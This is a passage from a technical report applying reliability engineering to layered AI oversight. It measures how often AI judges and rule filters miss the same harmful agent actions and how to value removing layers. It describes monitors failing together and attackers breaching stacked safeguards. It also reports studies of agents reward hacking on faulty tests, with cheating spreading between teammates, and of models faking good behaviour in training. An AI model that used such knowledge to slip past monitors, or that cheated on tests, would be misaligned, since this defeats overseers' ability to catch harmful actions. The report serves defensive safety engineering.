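At 200 demands a year, the third layer prevents 2.9 misses in the difficulty model and 1.5 in the beta-factor model. At the invented $50,000 per miss, that is worth $147,000 or $74,000 a year. Subtracting the layer's invented cost of $60,000 leaves a net value of $87,000 or $14,000. An efficiency review could easily keep the layer at $87,000 and drop it at $14,000, even though the test results for pairs of layers are identical in both cases.

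The two models make different assumptions about the hardest cases. A beta factor of 0.1 means in effect that about 1% of cases defeat every check, however many the firm adds, and that the rest are all equally hard. In the half-and-half example no case is hopeless, and a new check stops even a hard one 81% of the time. Testing checks in pairs measures the mean and variance of difficulty, but it doesn't show whether the variance comes from a few hopeless cases or many fairly hard ones. For three checks from one process, these pair results are compatible with any joint miss rate from roughly 0.003 to 0.011. The half-and-half example is near the bottom of that range and the beta-factor model is near the top.

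To find out, a firm has to run all three layers on the same cases and count how many get past all of them. The test has to be large to distinguish the two models. With 560 harmful actions, the number in Yang's test of agent safeguards, the difficulty model predicts that about two will get past all three layers and the beta-factor model predicts about six, so chance could easily hide the difference. With 5,000 actions, the predictions are 17 and 54.

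### Checks with different weak points

Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that the same cases are hard for both checks. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. They allowed two development methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty for every case. Both checks then miss an action with probability θA(x) × θB(x), and the average over all demands is

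joint miss rate = pA × pB + covariance of θA and θB

where pA and pB are the miss rates of the two checks. The covariance measures whether the cases that are harder than average for one check are also harder than average for the other. If A and B are the same method, the covariance is the variance and the formula is Eckhardt and Lee's. But a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative.

Suppose check A misses 1% of one half of the cases and 19% of the other half, as before, while check B misses 19% of the first half and 1% of the second. Each misses 10% overall. In either half, the probability that both miss a given action is 0.01 × 0.19, so the joint miss rate is 0.0019. This is about a fifth of the rate for independent checks and about a tenth of the rate for two checks with the same weak points. At 200 demands a year, choosing B over a second check like A prevents another 3.2 joint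 misses a year, worth $162,000 on the invented figures.

Even a check that is much weaker overall can be the better one to pair with A. If B missed 49% of the cases that are easy for A and 1% of those that are hard for A, its own miss rate would be 25%. Together, A and B would miss 0.34% of cases, the same as three checks like A.

Plain independence requires only that the covariance be zero, which happens whenever all cases are equally hard for one of the checks. For example, a perfect reviewer who looked at a random 90% of actions would have a 10% chance of missing any given case, whatever the other layers had missed.

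A rule filter and an AI judge may have opposite weak points, since a script can hide a command from the filter and a persuasive comment can mislead the judge. But a well-disguised action may defeat both, and only testing both checks on the same cases can show whether their differences outweigh their shared failures. The language-model experiments give little reason to expect two models to fail independently, since even the least correlated pair in Nogueira and colleagues' study failed together somewhat more often than chance would predict.

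### A complex check and a possibly perfect one

Covariance is hard to estimate for very reliable systems because they so rarely fail together. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way to avoid estimating it for one kind of pair of systems. The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. One depends on about 100,000 lines of code, which nobody could plausibly claim to be free of faults. The other is hard-wired and so simple that engineers might reasonably believe it has no design faults.

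Call the complex check A and the simple one B. B is perfect if it will never miss a demand, however long it runs. If B is perfect, nothing gets through. A demand can therefore get through only if A misses it and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then assume the worst, which is that an imperfect B misses everything that A misses. Even so,

joint miss rate ≤ A's miss rate × probability that B is imperfect

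Multiplication is safe here because B's design either has a flaw or doesn't, whichever action B is checking. If A misses an action, the action is probably hard, so a flawed B is more likely to miss it too. But A's miss is not evidence about whether B has a flaw.

If A misses 1 in 1,000 cases and there is a 1 in 100 chance that B is imperfect, the bound on their joint miss rate is 1 in 100,000. Littlewood and Rushby add another 1 in 100,000 for causes common to both, such as a mistaken idea of what counts as dangerous, for a total of 2 in 100,000. The probability of imperfection is a measure of an assessor's doubt, not an observable frequency. If B has a flaw, the joint miss rate could be as high as A's.

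The argument makes strong assumptions. Each check must be able to stop a demand alone, and the checks must share very little machinery. To count as perfect, B must meet the real safety need, so proving that it matches its written specification isn't enough if the specification is wrong. A single known miss disproves perfection. Long testing can't establish it, since Littlewood and colleagues calculate that even 99% confidence in a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,600 tests without a failure. The strongest support for perfection comes from a design simple enough to analyse completely.

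The assessor's doubts about the two checks must also be unrelated, apart from the allowance for common causes. They may not be, because an assessor who sees A fail may wonder whether the engineers understood the problem at all, and so whether B is sound. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues return to this difficulty in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, where they consider a simple check that is only "quasi-perfect".

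A simple check can be present and still fail to help. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device monitored the fuel levels and could raise an alarm, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both main fuel computers had failed. One of these computers still counted as healthy although it could no longer send commands to the pumps. Littlewood and Rushby trace the failure to a mistaken idea of what "healthy" meant in the requirements for both the fuel computers and the warning system.

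The rule filter in Yang's test fails the standard because it missed 13.4% of harmful actions. The probability that it is imperfect is therefore 1, so the bound equals the miss rate of the AI judge used alongside it. The filter may still be useful, but the bound doesn't reflect that. A list of text patterns will probably never meet the standard, because there are too many ways to write the same command.

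A narrower rule could come much closer. The firm in the running example could set its live database to refuse every deletion from the agent's account. This rule blocks the operation itself, so hiding the command in a script makes no difference. It is also short enough for an engineer to check completely. Suppose 60 of the 200 yearly demands are such deletions, the AI judge misses 10% of them, and the firm puts the chance of a flaw in the rule at 1% (all invented figures). The judge alone would let through 6 a year. With the rule, the expected number is at most 0.06, before any allowance for common causes. The rule doesn't cover the other 140 demands, and the judge would still miss about 14 of those.

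The rule would also stop deletions that the user wants. Any check can avoid misses by blocking everything, and Littlewood and Rushby treat unnecessary activations of the simple check as a separate drawback. Mistakes in the requirements are harder to see. If the rule depends on a list of live databases and someone has recorded one of them as a test copy, the rule will let the deletion through, and the judge may well approve it because of the same record. Ghanem argues that fixed rules and formal proofs for checking software avoid the blind spots that language models share, but only for the kinds of fault they cover, and that an error in the specification passes every check.

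Attackers also weaken the argument, which assumes that a flaw in B doesn't affect which actions reach A. An attacker who finds the flaw will send actions that exploit it, and A may be worse than usual at catching them. The firm would then need to know A's miss rate on those actions, which may be much higher than its miss rate in an ordinary test.

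## How often AI checks miss the same cases

Difficulty theory explains why separately built AI judges can miss the same harmful action, but not how often they do. Yang's test provides figures for this, and they rank a rule filter above a second AI judge. The multiplication rule had put the second judge slightly ahead.

### One rule filter and four AI judges

Yang assembled 1,119 agent actions, each labeled allow, warn or block. The 560 labeled "block" are the demands. Yang's project had used 300 of the actions to tune the rule filter. The project team wrote another 630 and added any missing rules that these exposed. The remaining 189 concern cloud accounts, databases, software supply chains and other areas that the rules do not target.

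The judges were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three Anthropic models, Claude Haiku, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus. They saw each action without its human-written description, which often gave the answer away. Haiku and Opus each missed 10.5% of the demands (59 of 560). The table shows how Opus did when combined with Haiku and when combined with the rule filter, which missed 13.4% (75 of 560). The predictions assume that one check's misses are unrelated to another's, and the yearly figures use the invented 200 demands.

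| Stack | Predicted joint miss rate | Observed joint miss rate | Predicted misses a year | Misses a year at the observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus and Haiku | 1.1% | 5.2% | 2.2 | 10.4 |
| Opus and the rule filter | 1.4% | 1.3% | 2.8 | 2.5 |

Haiku is more accurate than the filter, but it tends to miss the same actions as Opus. Opus missed 49% of the actions that Haiku missed and only 6% of those that Haiku stopped. Opus's miss rate was almost the same whether the filter had missed an action (9%) or stopped it (11%).

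These rates are based on 29 joint misses for the two judges and 7 for Opus and the filter. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 3.5% to 7% for the judges and from 0.5% to 2.6% for Opus and the filter, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

### Phi and the effective number of layers

The *correlation of misses*, or phi (φ), condenses such a comparison into one number:

φ = (J − p₁p₂) ÷ √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

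where J is the observed joint miss rate and p₁ and p₂ are the layers' own miss rates. The numerator is the gap between the observed rate and the multiplication rule. For Haiku and Opus it is 0.0518 − 0.0111, or 0.0407. The denominator is 0.0943, so φ is 0.43.

When two layers have the same miss rate, φ measures how far their joint miss rate lies from the rate that unrelated misses would give towards the rate that identical misses would give. For Haiku and Opus, φ is 0.43, so their joint miss rate lies 43% of the way from 1.1% to 10.5%. For Opus and the rule filter, φ is −0.02, which is practically zero.

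Layers with unequal miss rates can't reach a φ of 1, because the weaker layer must miss some cases that the stronger one stops. With miss rates of 10% and 50%, the maximum is 0.33. φ can therefore be modest even when the weaker layer misses almost every case that the stronger one misses.

The *effective number of layers* is the number of independent layers that would give the joint miss rate actually observed. If each layer misses a share p of demands, it is the n for which pⁿ = J, so

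n = ln J ÷ ln p

If the miss rates differ, Yang uses their geometric mean for p, which is √(p₁p₂) for two layers. Haiku and Opus come to ln 0.0518 ÷ ln 0.1054, or 1.32, so the firm pays for two judges but gets the protection of about one and a third. Opus and the filter come to 2.06, which is above 2 because they had slightly fewer joint misses than independence would predict. The number measures independence, not quality. Two independent layers that each miss half of all demands count as two full layers, even though together they let a quarter of the demands through.

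Fitting the beta-factor formula to Haiku and Opus gives a β of about 0.46, since 0.46 × 0.105 + (0.54 × 0.105)² is roughly 0.052. The nuclear values for pumps and generators are mostly around 0.01. A β of 0.46 would mean that all judges of this kind fail together on about 4.8% of demands, however many the firm adds. Yang's results for three judges are consistent with this. With Sonnet added, the joint miss rate was still 4.6%, because 26 of the 29 actions that got past Haiku and Opus also got past Sonnet.

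### Other vendors and other versions

The results for the remaining pairs are similar. If a "review" verdict counts as a miss, φ is between 0.33 and 0.60 for the six pairs of judges and between −0.03 and 0.05 for the four pairs of a judge and the rule filter. Two judges are worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and a judge with the filter is worth 1.9 to 2.1.

Choosing a judge from a different vendor made little difference. Yang also ran a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on 431 of the demands. Pairing it with each of the other four judges gave the equivalent of 1.26 to 1.34 layers, compared with 1.22 to 1.32 for pairs of Anthropic judges.

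Miss rates changed much more between runs than correlations did. Sonnet 5 missed 95 demands. The older Sonnet 4.6 missed 21, but it stopped 76 of the 379 harmless actions, compared with 4 for Sonnet 5. Opus 4.8 missed 48 demands in one run and 72 in another, apparently because Yang had presented the cases differently. In every run, the judges' misses overlapped heavily with each other but hardly at all with the filter's.

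A judge can also change without anyone noticing. Yang requested Opus 5 for the main test, but the service answered 50 of the 112 batches with Opus 4.8, and in 36 of those 50 the only sign was the model name in the log. A firm that measures miss rates once and doesn't log which model answered may be relying on rates for a judge it no longer uses.

### Unfamiliar cases and the limits of the result

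The rule filter did well only where someone had written rules for the area. It missed about 6% of demands in the two collections that had shaped its rules and 52.9% (46 of 87) in the unfamiliar one. Suppose a firm's agent works mainly in an unfamiliar area and its AI judge still misses 10.5% of demands. If the judge's and the filter's misses were unrelated, both would miss the same demand 5.6% of the time (0.529 × 0.105), slightly worse than the 5.2% for two judges.

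The filter's independence may not hold on other data either. On 558 risky command-line snippets from another research team, the filter missed 77% and the three Anthropic judges missed between 60% and 73%. Combining the filter with a judge gave a result slightly closer to complete overlap than to independence.

Even on the main test, Yang does not claim to have established independence. Yang set a standard in advance using the *odds ratio*, which compares the odds that a judge misses an action the filter missed with the odds that it misses one the filter stopped. A ratio of 1 means no relationship. To pass, a judge and filter pair needed a ratio reliably between 0.5 and 2, and no pair met that standard. The plausible range was 0.37 to 1.79 for Opus and 0.31 to 10 for GPT-5.5.

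All four pairs did meet a looser standard, a φ below 0.3, but Yang discarded it as too weak because a pair of judges with an odds ratio of 8.5 also met it. The test detected no overlap between the filter and the judges, but it was too small to rule out a moderate overlap.

### When a referral to a human counts as a catch

GPT-5.5 answered "review" on 47 demands, while the other judges did so on 2 to 17. Yang calculated every result twice, once counting "review" as a catch and once as a miss. Five conclusions changed, and each time GPT-5.5 looked better when "review" counted as a catch.

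| Conclusion | "Review" counts as a catch | "Review" counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate of GPT-5.5 | 1.4%, far below the other judges | 9.8%, close to Opus |
| φ between GPT-5.5 and the other judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | At least 0.33 |
| Effective number of layers for GPT-5.5 and one other judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |
| Misses that GPT-5.5 prevents as a fourth judge | 21 | 13 |
| Comparisons in which a judge with the filter clearly beats two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

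Yang describes all five as reversals, although some are only changes of degree. How referrals are counted still has a large effect on the whole stack. The four judges jointly missed 5 demands if referrals count as catches and 19 if they count as misses. For the firm in the running example, those are rates of 1.8 and 6.8 a year.

Counting referrals as partial misses, as nuclear analysts do with partial failures, gives a figure in between. The testers in Anthropic's approval experiment refused about 14% of dangerous commands. If the firm's reviewers did no better, they would stop about 6 of the 47 referrals, and GPT-5.5's miss rate would be 8.7%. People may pay more attention to an explicit referral than to a routine prompt, so the firm would need to test its own reviewers.

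### Shared errors in other tests of AI models

Two large studies in 2025 found that language models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even if they came from different companies. The 60% isn't a φ, because it doesn't measure how often both models are wrong.

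*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trend and a further problem. All nine AI judges in the experiment gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for those models' accuracy. A judge may therefore be too lenient with an agent built on a similar model. For example, if the agent mistakes a live database for a test copy, the judge may make the same mistake. Yang's test doesn't measure this effect because its harmful actions were test cases, not an agent's own errors.

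Research in 2026 has extended these findings to panels of judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten judges choose the better of two responses. The panel consisted of five small open-weight models (models that anyone can download), each with two styles of prompt. The average correlation between their errors was 0.21. A formula from survey statistics turns this into an effective number of votes:

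effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation. The ten judges come to 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.206), or 3.5.

Effective layers differ from effective votes because the number of layers depends on how often every judge is wrong at once. The formula for effective votes measures how much random error remains after averaging the judges' votes, and Hossain and colleagues warn that it doesn't predict how often the majority is right.

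*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) provides data for comparing the two measures. Nine judges from seven model families decided how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators. The nine judges provided 2.2 effective votes, while the equivalent figures for human annotators ranged from 4.0 to 5.8. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were unrelated, that would happen about once in 25,000 items. Yang's formula gives 2.6 effective layers, so on either measure most of the nine judges add almost nothing. Some of the shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, which would make the overlap look worse than it is.

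Difficulty accounts for some of the overlap, but how much depends on how difficulty is measured. Yang measured it by how many other layers missed a case, and attributed between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint misses to it. Kohli measured it by how much the human annotators disagreed, and found that difficulty alone would produce an average φ of only 0.06, compared with the observed 0.39. A likely reason for the difference is that models and people often find different cases hard.

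### Better judges with more similar errors

The most capable judges in Hossain and colleagues' study shared more of their errors than the small ones. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were right 92% of the time on average. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, and shared errors were 7.7 times as common as they would be if the errors were independent. The correlation between the errors of one of the leading models and those of a small open-weight model was only about 0.07.

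As a rough calculation from these averages, two leading judges that each err on 8% of cases, and whose errors have a φ of 0.56, would both err on 4.8% of cases. A leading judge and a small one that errs on 34%, with a φ of 0.07, would both err on 3.6%. The small judge is the better second layer by this measure, although it makes more than four times as many errors. However, it would probably also stop many harmless actions, and choosing between two responses is a different task from spotting a dangerous command. The calculation is therefore a reason to test a weaker, less similar judge before deciding whether to install it.

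An average correlation can also be misleading. In one experiment, Hossain and colleagues created a group of cases on which several judges with the same bias were all wrong. As they increased the share of such cases to 20%, the judges' majority decisions became less reliable, but the average correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07. The effective number of votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0, so the panel appeared more independent as it got worse. A firm should therefore look at the joint misses as well as the average correlation.

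A different output format does not make a model's errors independent either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. Of the errors each decision model was most confident about, ordinary AI judges repeated 96% for one model and 87% for the other. If the errors were independent, they would have repeated about half. The ordinary judges cost 16 to 357 times as much to run, so a decision model may be a good replacement for one, but adding it to an existing judge would probably catch little that the judge misses. Yang's rule filter is therefore the only check in these studies whose misses were nearly unrelated to those of the AI judges.

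### Failures that spread between agents

These tests all treat each case as separate, but agents that share their work can pass a failure on to each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (November 2026) gave about 20,000 agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Among agents running one OpenAI model, 7% cheated when working alone, and 94% cheated when they could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work.

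Cheating still spread to some other agents after a reviewer caught it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw the cheat in the team's records went on to cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

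The agents in this study were doing the work, not checking it, so the results don't give a φ for oversight layers, but they do matter for estimating yearly misses. Multiplying demands by the joint miss rate assumes that one miss doesn't cause another. If a missed action stays on record as accepted work, other agents may copy it, and the stack has already failed to stop that kind of action once. If each miss caused an average of 0.5 more misses (an invented figure), the two judges' 10.4 yearly misses would become 10.4 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), or about 21.

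AI judges that can read one another's past verdicts might copy mistakes in a similar way, though Vaid did not test this. Limiting what agents carry over seems to help. Within one conversation, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem after seeing a cheat accepted. When fresh agents took over with only written notes, 39% cheated, not much above the 32% for agents that had seen no cheat.

### Failure modes shared by alignment techniques

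Shared failures may begin in the training that is supposed to make an agent safe, before the agent reaches any oversight layer. In a conceptual analysis, Dung and Mai judged from the literature whether each of seven possible failure conditions would undermine each of seven techniques for training or designing safe AI. They describe their results as highly exploratory.

Three of the techniques are easy to add to current training: learning from human ratings, learning from another AI's ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. Dung and Mai conclude that these share almost all their failure modes. For example, each could fail if a model learns to fake good behaviour early in training, or if judging an answer is no easier than producing it. Dung and Mai attribute much of the overlap to a common training process, which nuclear engineers would call a coupling factor.

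They see more promise in combining debate, where two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, with representation engineering, which alters a model's internal activity. Debate could expose a model that is faking good behaviour, and representation engineering avoids most of debate's other weaknesses. Both could still fail if a model's good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

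The analysis can guide a search for shared causes, but it can't be used to calculate φ or β because it doesn't include how often each condition occurs. Two techniques that share five failure modes may fail together less often than two that share one very likely failure mode.

### Joint failures under attack

Nobody in Yang's test adapted the harmful actions to the layers, but an attacker would. There is then more than one way to measure whether safeguards fail together. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) distinguish three quantities in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* and measure each on seven safeguards around a small chat model, using 100 harmful requests.

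| Quantity | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same behaviours vulnerable | Which of the 100 requests an attacker can get past each safeguard when attacking it separately | φ of 0.49 to 0.65 for the 15 pairs without the strongest safeguard |
| Same inputs missed | Which of 800 identical inputs each safeguard fails to stop | φ of 0.02 to 1.00 |
| Assembled stack breached | How often an attacker gets past all the safeguards working together | 57% of attempts against the six weaker safeguards |

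Most of the correlation in the results for vulnerable behaviours comes from some requests being easier to get the model to fulfil, so it is not strong evidence that the safeguards share weaknesses. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack twice with no safeguard in place, the two runs had a φ of 0.62. The highest φ for shared inputs is also misleading, because it comes from two safeguards that stopped none of the 800 inputs. Their results matched each other perfectly, but they also matched the results with no safeguard.

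These quantities are not interchangeable. An attacker might get a harmful request past a rule filter in one form and past an AI judge in another, while each layer stops the form that defeats the other. Both layers would then be vulnerable to the same behaviour without missing any of the same inputs. Shared misses on a fixed set of inputs also don't predict whether an attacker can breach the whole stack, because the attacker can look for new inputs that pass every layer. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) found that checks that read the same source tend to be deceived together.

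Safeguards can also interfere with one another. Two of the seven changed how the chat model produced its response, so the others were working under different conditions from when Alotaibi and Ahmed tested them alone. They predicted from the separate results for the six weaker safeguards that 47% of attempts would succeed against the six combined, but 57% did. The best of the six let through 65% by itself, so combining them helped, but less than half as much as predicted.

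False alarms increased as well. The seven safeguards together refused 83 of 100 harmless requests, including 23 that none of them had refused when tested alone. Adding up separate false-alarm counts is therefore safe only for layers that allow or block an action and change nothing else.

These experiments used single messages to two small, older models, so the percentages don't apply to a current agent stack, but the distinction between the quantities still does. Yang's 5.2% and 1.3% are rates of shared misses on fixed inputs, which is the right measure for an agent's ordinary mistakes. A firm that expects attackers needs to test the assembled stack with more than one method of attack. The strongest safeguard in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study let through 3% of attempts with one kind of attack and 19% with another, even though the second made only about a thirtieth as many tries.

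## What is lost when one layer is removed, and when several are

When several AI judges stop the same actions, a firm can lose any one of them with little harm, but not all of them. The difference is large in Yang's test. The table shows what happens if a firm starts with all four judges, keeps GPT-5.5, and removes one or more of the three Anthropic judges. It assumes the firm has nobody to act on a "review" verdict, so a referral counts as a miss. Where the table gives several figures, the result depends on which judges are removed.

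| Judges removed | Demands missed, out of 560 | Catches lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 0 |
| One | 19, 22 or 25 | 0, 3 or 6 |
| Two | 27, 31 or 32 | 8, 12 or 13 |
| All three | 55 | 36 |

Removing each of the three Anthropic judges separately loses a total of 9 catches, but removing all three together loses 36. (This comparison is calculated from the misses Yang reports and is not one of Yang's results.) Those 36 are demands that GPT-5.5 misses and at least one Anthropic judge stops. Only one judge stops 9 of them, two stop 15, and all three stop 12. Removing one judge at a time loses only the 9, because another judge still stops the other 27.

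With invented figures of 200 demands a year, $50,000 per miss and $60,000 per judge, removing only the first, second or third judge would lose nothing, $54,000 or $107,000 a year, respectively. A reviewer relying on these separate figures would cut the first two judges, expecting to save $120,000 and lose $54,000. But cutting two judges loses 8 to 13 catches, worth $143,000 to $232,000. The same mistake can happen when different managers each review one judge and assume the others will stay.

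The firm can avoid this by recalculating after each cut. Once it has removed the judge with no unique catches, removing either of the other two would lose at least 8 catches, worth more than twice what that judge costs. The firm should stop after the first cut. It can recount the misses from the verdicts it already has, without running a new test.

*SAFESHIELD* (2026), a safety framework for small language models, provides a more extreme example. Its developers sent 400 harmful prompts to a model with one check on incoming requests and another on outgoing answers. With both checks in place, 1 prompt succeeded. Removing the output check made no difference, removing the input check raised the number to 27, and removing both raised it to 66. The output check therefore looks worthless while the input check works, but prevents 39 harmful answers when it doesn't. (The output check also looks for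 invented facts, which these prompts don't test.)

Removing the input check also raised the average time per prompt from 0.3 to 4.0 seconds, because more of the harmful requests then reached the model and the output check, which are much slower. A reviewer who counted only the input check's own running time would expect its removal to save time. The result might differ for harmless requests, which go through every stage anyway.

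### Three ways to credit a layer

A layer's *last-in contribution* is the number of catches that no other layer makes. Its *first-in contribution* is the number of catches it would make if it were the only layer. Its *Shapley value* is the average number of catches it adds, taken over all the orders in which a firm could add the layers.

Without GPT-5.5, the firm has only the three Anthropic judges, which make a small example. Alone, Haiku stops 484 of the 560 demands, Opus 499 and Sonnet 453. Haiku and Opus together stop 525, Haiku and Sonnet 508, Opus and Sonnet 507, and all three 528. The judges can be added in six orders. In the first row below, Haiku stops 484, adding Opus brings the total to 525, and adding Sonnet brings it to 528.

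| Order | Haiku adds | Opus adds | Sonnet adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, Opus, Sonnet | 484 | 41 | 3 |
| Haiku, Sonnet, Opus | 484 | 20 | 24 |
| Opus, Haiku, Sonnet | 26 | 499 | 3 |
| Opus, Sonnet, Haiku | 21 | 499 | 8 |
| Sonnet, Haiku, Opus | 55 | 20 | 453 |
| Sonnet, Opus, Haiku | 21 | 54 | 453 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 181.8 | 188.8 | 157.3 |

When no layer's verdict affects another's, dividing each catch equally among the layers that make it gives the Shapley value directly. Sonnet makes 3 catches alone, 26 with one other judge and 424 with both, so its Shapley value is 3 + 26/2 + 424/3, or 157.3.

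The last-in contribution measures what the firm would lose by cutting one layer now. Sonnet's 3 unique catches are worth $54,000 a year, slightly less than its invented cost, so the firm could remove it. Sonnet's Shapley value is $2.8 million, but most of that is credit for actions that Haiku or Opus would still stop.

The first-in contribution helps a firm that is building a stack from nothing choose its first layer. After that, the firm needs to know what each candidate would add to the layers already chosen. If it starts with Opus, Haiku adds 26 catches and Sonnet then adds 3.

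This method can miss the best combination. GPT-5.5 misses the fewest demands alone, and the rule filter is its best partner. Together they miss 10, but Opus and the filter miss only 7. That difference could be due to chance. Comparing every combination avoids the problem, and five layers have only 31.

A firm can also misjudge an upgrade if it tests the layer alone. Yang added a set of cloud-security rules to the filter, which cut the filter's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. When the filter ran with any three of the judges, the new rules added no catches. A crude blocklist of 50 patterns, on its own, missed 86% of demands, but it added two or three catches to each group of three judges.

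The Shapley value suits a firm that wants to divide the cost of a stack among teams, or credit for it among suppliers. The shares add up to the stack's total catches, and layers that contribute equally receive equal credit. In the example, the judges together stop 528 demands, but their last-in contributions add up to only 44 and their first-in contributions to 1,436.

Power-grid planners have a similar problem when they credit wind farms, solar panels and batteries with preventing blackouts. ESIG (2026), an association of grid engineers, describes a portfolio's value as the sum of each resource's marginal contribution plus "interactive effects" that belong to no single resource. In the earlier example with GPT-5.5, the marginal contributions are the 9 catches and the interactive effects are the other 27. Any way of dividing those 27 among the layers, including Shapley's, is a convention.

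PJM (2020), a US grid operator, wanted a method of sharing credit that did not depend on how planners group resources. The Shapley value does depend on grouping. If Opus's supplier entered an identical copy as a fourth judge, the stack would still stop 528 demands, but Opus's credit would rise from 189 to 269, counting both copies. A firm that pays suppliers by Shapley value should therefore count near-identical judges as one.

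### Four importance measures from nuclear engineering

Nuclear engineers rank equipment with *importance measures*, which compare the present risk (R) with the risk if a component were unavailable (R₊) and the risk if it never failed (R₋). For an oversight stack, the risk can be the expected number of misses a year.

*Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983) defined two measures of a component's importance. *Risk achievement worth* is the factor by which risk rises without the component, and it helps engineers decide what to keep in good order. *Risk reduction worth* is the factor by which risk would fall if the component were perfect, and it helps them decide what to improve. A third measure, *Fussell-Vesely importance*, is the share of present risk that a perfect component would remove. A fourth, *Birnbaum importance*, is the difference between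 the risk without the component and the risk with a perfect one.

The table applies all four to a layer that works beside Opus, counting "review" as a catch. As before, Opus alone misses 59 of the 560 demands (21.1 a year). Opus and Haiku together miss 29, and Opus and the rule filter together miss 7.

| Measure | Formula | Haiku beside Opus | Rule filter beside Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk achievement worth | R₊ ÷ R | 59/29, or 2.0 | 59/7, or 8.4 |
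| Risk reduction worth | R ÷ R₋ | Infinite | Infinite |
| Fussell-Vesely | (R − R₋) ÷ R | 1 | 1 |
| Birnbaum | R₊ − R₋ | 21.1 misses a year | 21.1 misses a year |

Only risk achievement worth distinguishes the two layers. If either were perfect, nothing would get through, so R₋ is zero for both. Risk reduction worth and Fussell-Vesely also contain the same information, since risk reduction worth equals 1 ÷ (1 − Fussell-Vesely), as Laitonen and Niemelä (2014) note. Birnbaum importance does not depend on how well the layer works now. It measures the most that a perfect partner for Opus could prevent, so it is useful for deciding where to spend on improvements, as *Component Importance Based on Dependence Measures* (2016) recommends.

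With only 7 joint misses to go on, the rule filter's 8.4 could plausibly be anything from about 4 to 20.

### What the measures leave out

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a group of experts that advises the NRC, examined these measures when the NRC was planning to use them to decide which equipment needed special treatment. Its letter *Proposed Plans for Developing Risk-Informed Revisions to 10 CFR Part 50* (1999) gives the example of a protection system that fails once in 100 demands, with a risk achievement worth of 100. If engineers add more protection systems that fail independently, the total risk falls and the plant relies less on the original system, but the original system's risk achievement worth is still 100.

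Yang's figures show a similar effect. With "review" counted as a miss, adding the rule filter to Opus alone cuts the misses from 61 to 7, a risk achievement worth of 8.7. Adding it to all four judges cuts them from 19 to 2, a worth of 9.5. The ratio is slightly higher with four judges, but the filter prevents only 17 misses, compared with 54 for Opus alone. On the invented figures, its value falls from $964,000 to $304,000 a year. A reviewer should therefore calculate the filter's dollar value from the difference in misses, not the ratio.

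A component's score also depends on risks that have nothing to do with it, so a gap elsewhere in the firm's oversight can make a useful layer look unimportant. In the committee's example, including earthquakes and other external events cuts the protection system's risk achievement worth from 100 to 10, although the system works as before. Suppose the firm's agent also causes 20 harmful actions a year through a route that no layer covers (an invented figure). The rule filter's risk achievement worth beside Opus would then fall from 8.4 to 1.8, although the filter would still prevent 18.6 misses a year.

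A second letter, *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), warns that engineers usually calculate importance for one component at a time, although a decision may affect a whole group. A group can matter even if no single member does, as with the three Anthropic judges. When each is removed alone, leaving GPT-5.5 and the other two in place, their risk achievement worths are 1.0, 1.2 and 1.3, all below the cut-off of 2 used in some nuclear screening. When all three are removed together, the worth is 55/19, or 2.9.

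The committee added that incomplete risk assessments distort the scores and that nobody knew how the cut-offs related to a plant's actual risk. It preferred to calculate each decision's effect on total risk where possible. Nuclear engineers often can't do this, because they don't know how much a change in maintenance or testing rules would affect reliability. An AI firm that has every layer's verdict on the same cases can usually calculate the effect of removing one or more layers, at least when the removal doesn't change how the other layers behave.

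### Layers that depend on each other

Removing one layer may change how the others work. According to the 1999 letter, losing one of two redundant systems affects several parts of a risk calculation, including the chances of a shared failure and of a maintenance error that disables both. In an AI stack, one layer may determine which actions another receives, or act on another's verdicts.

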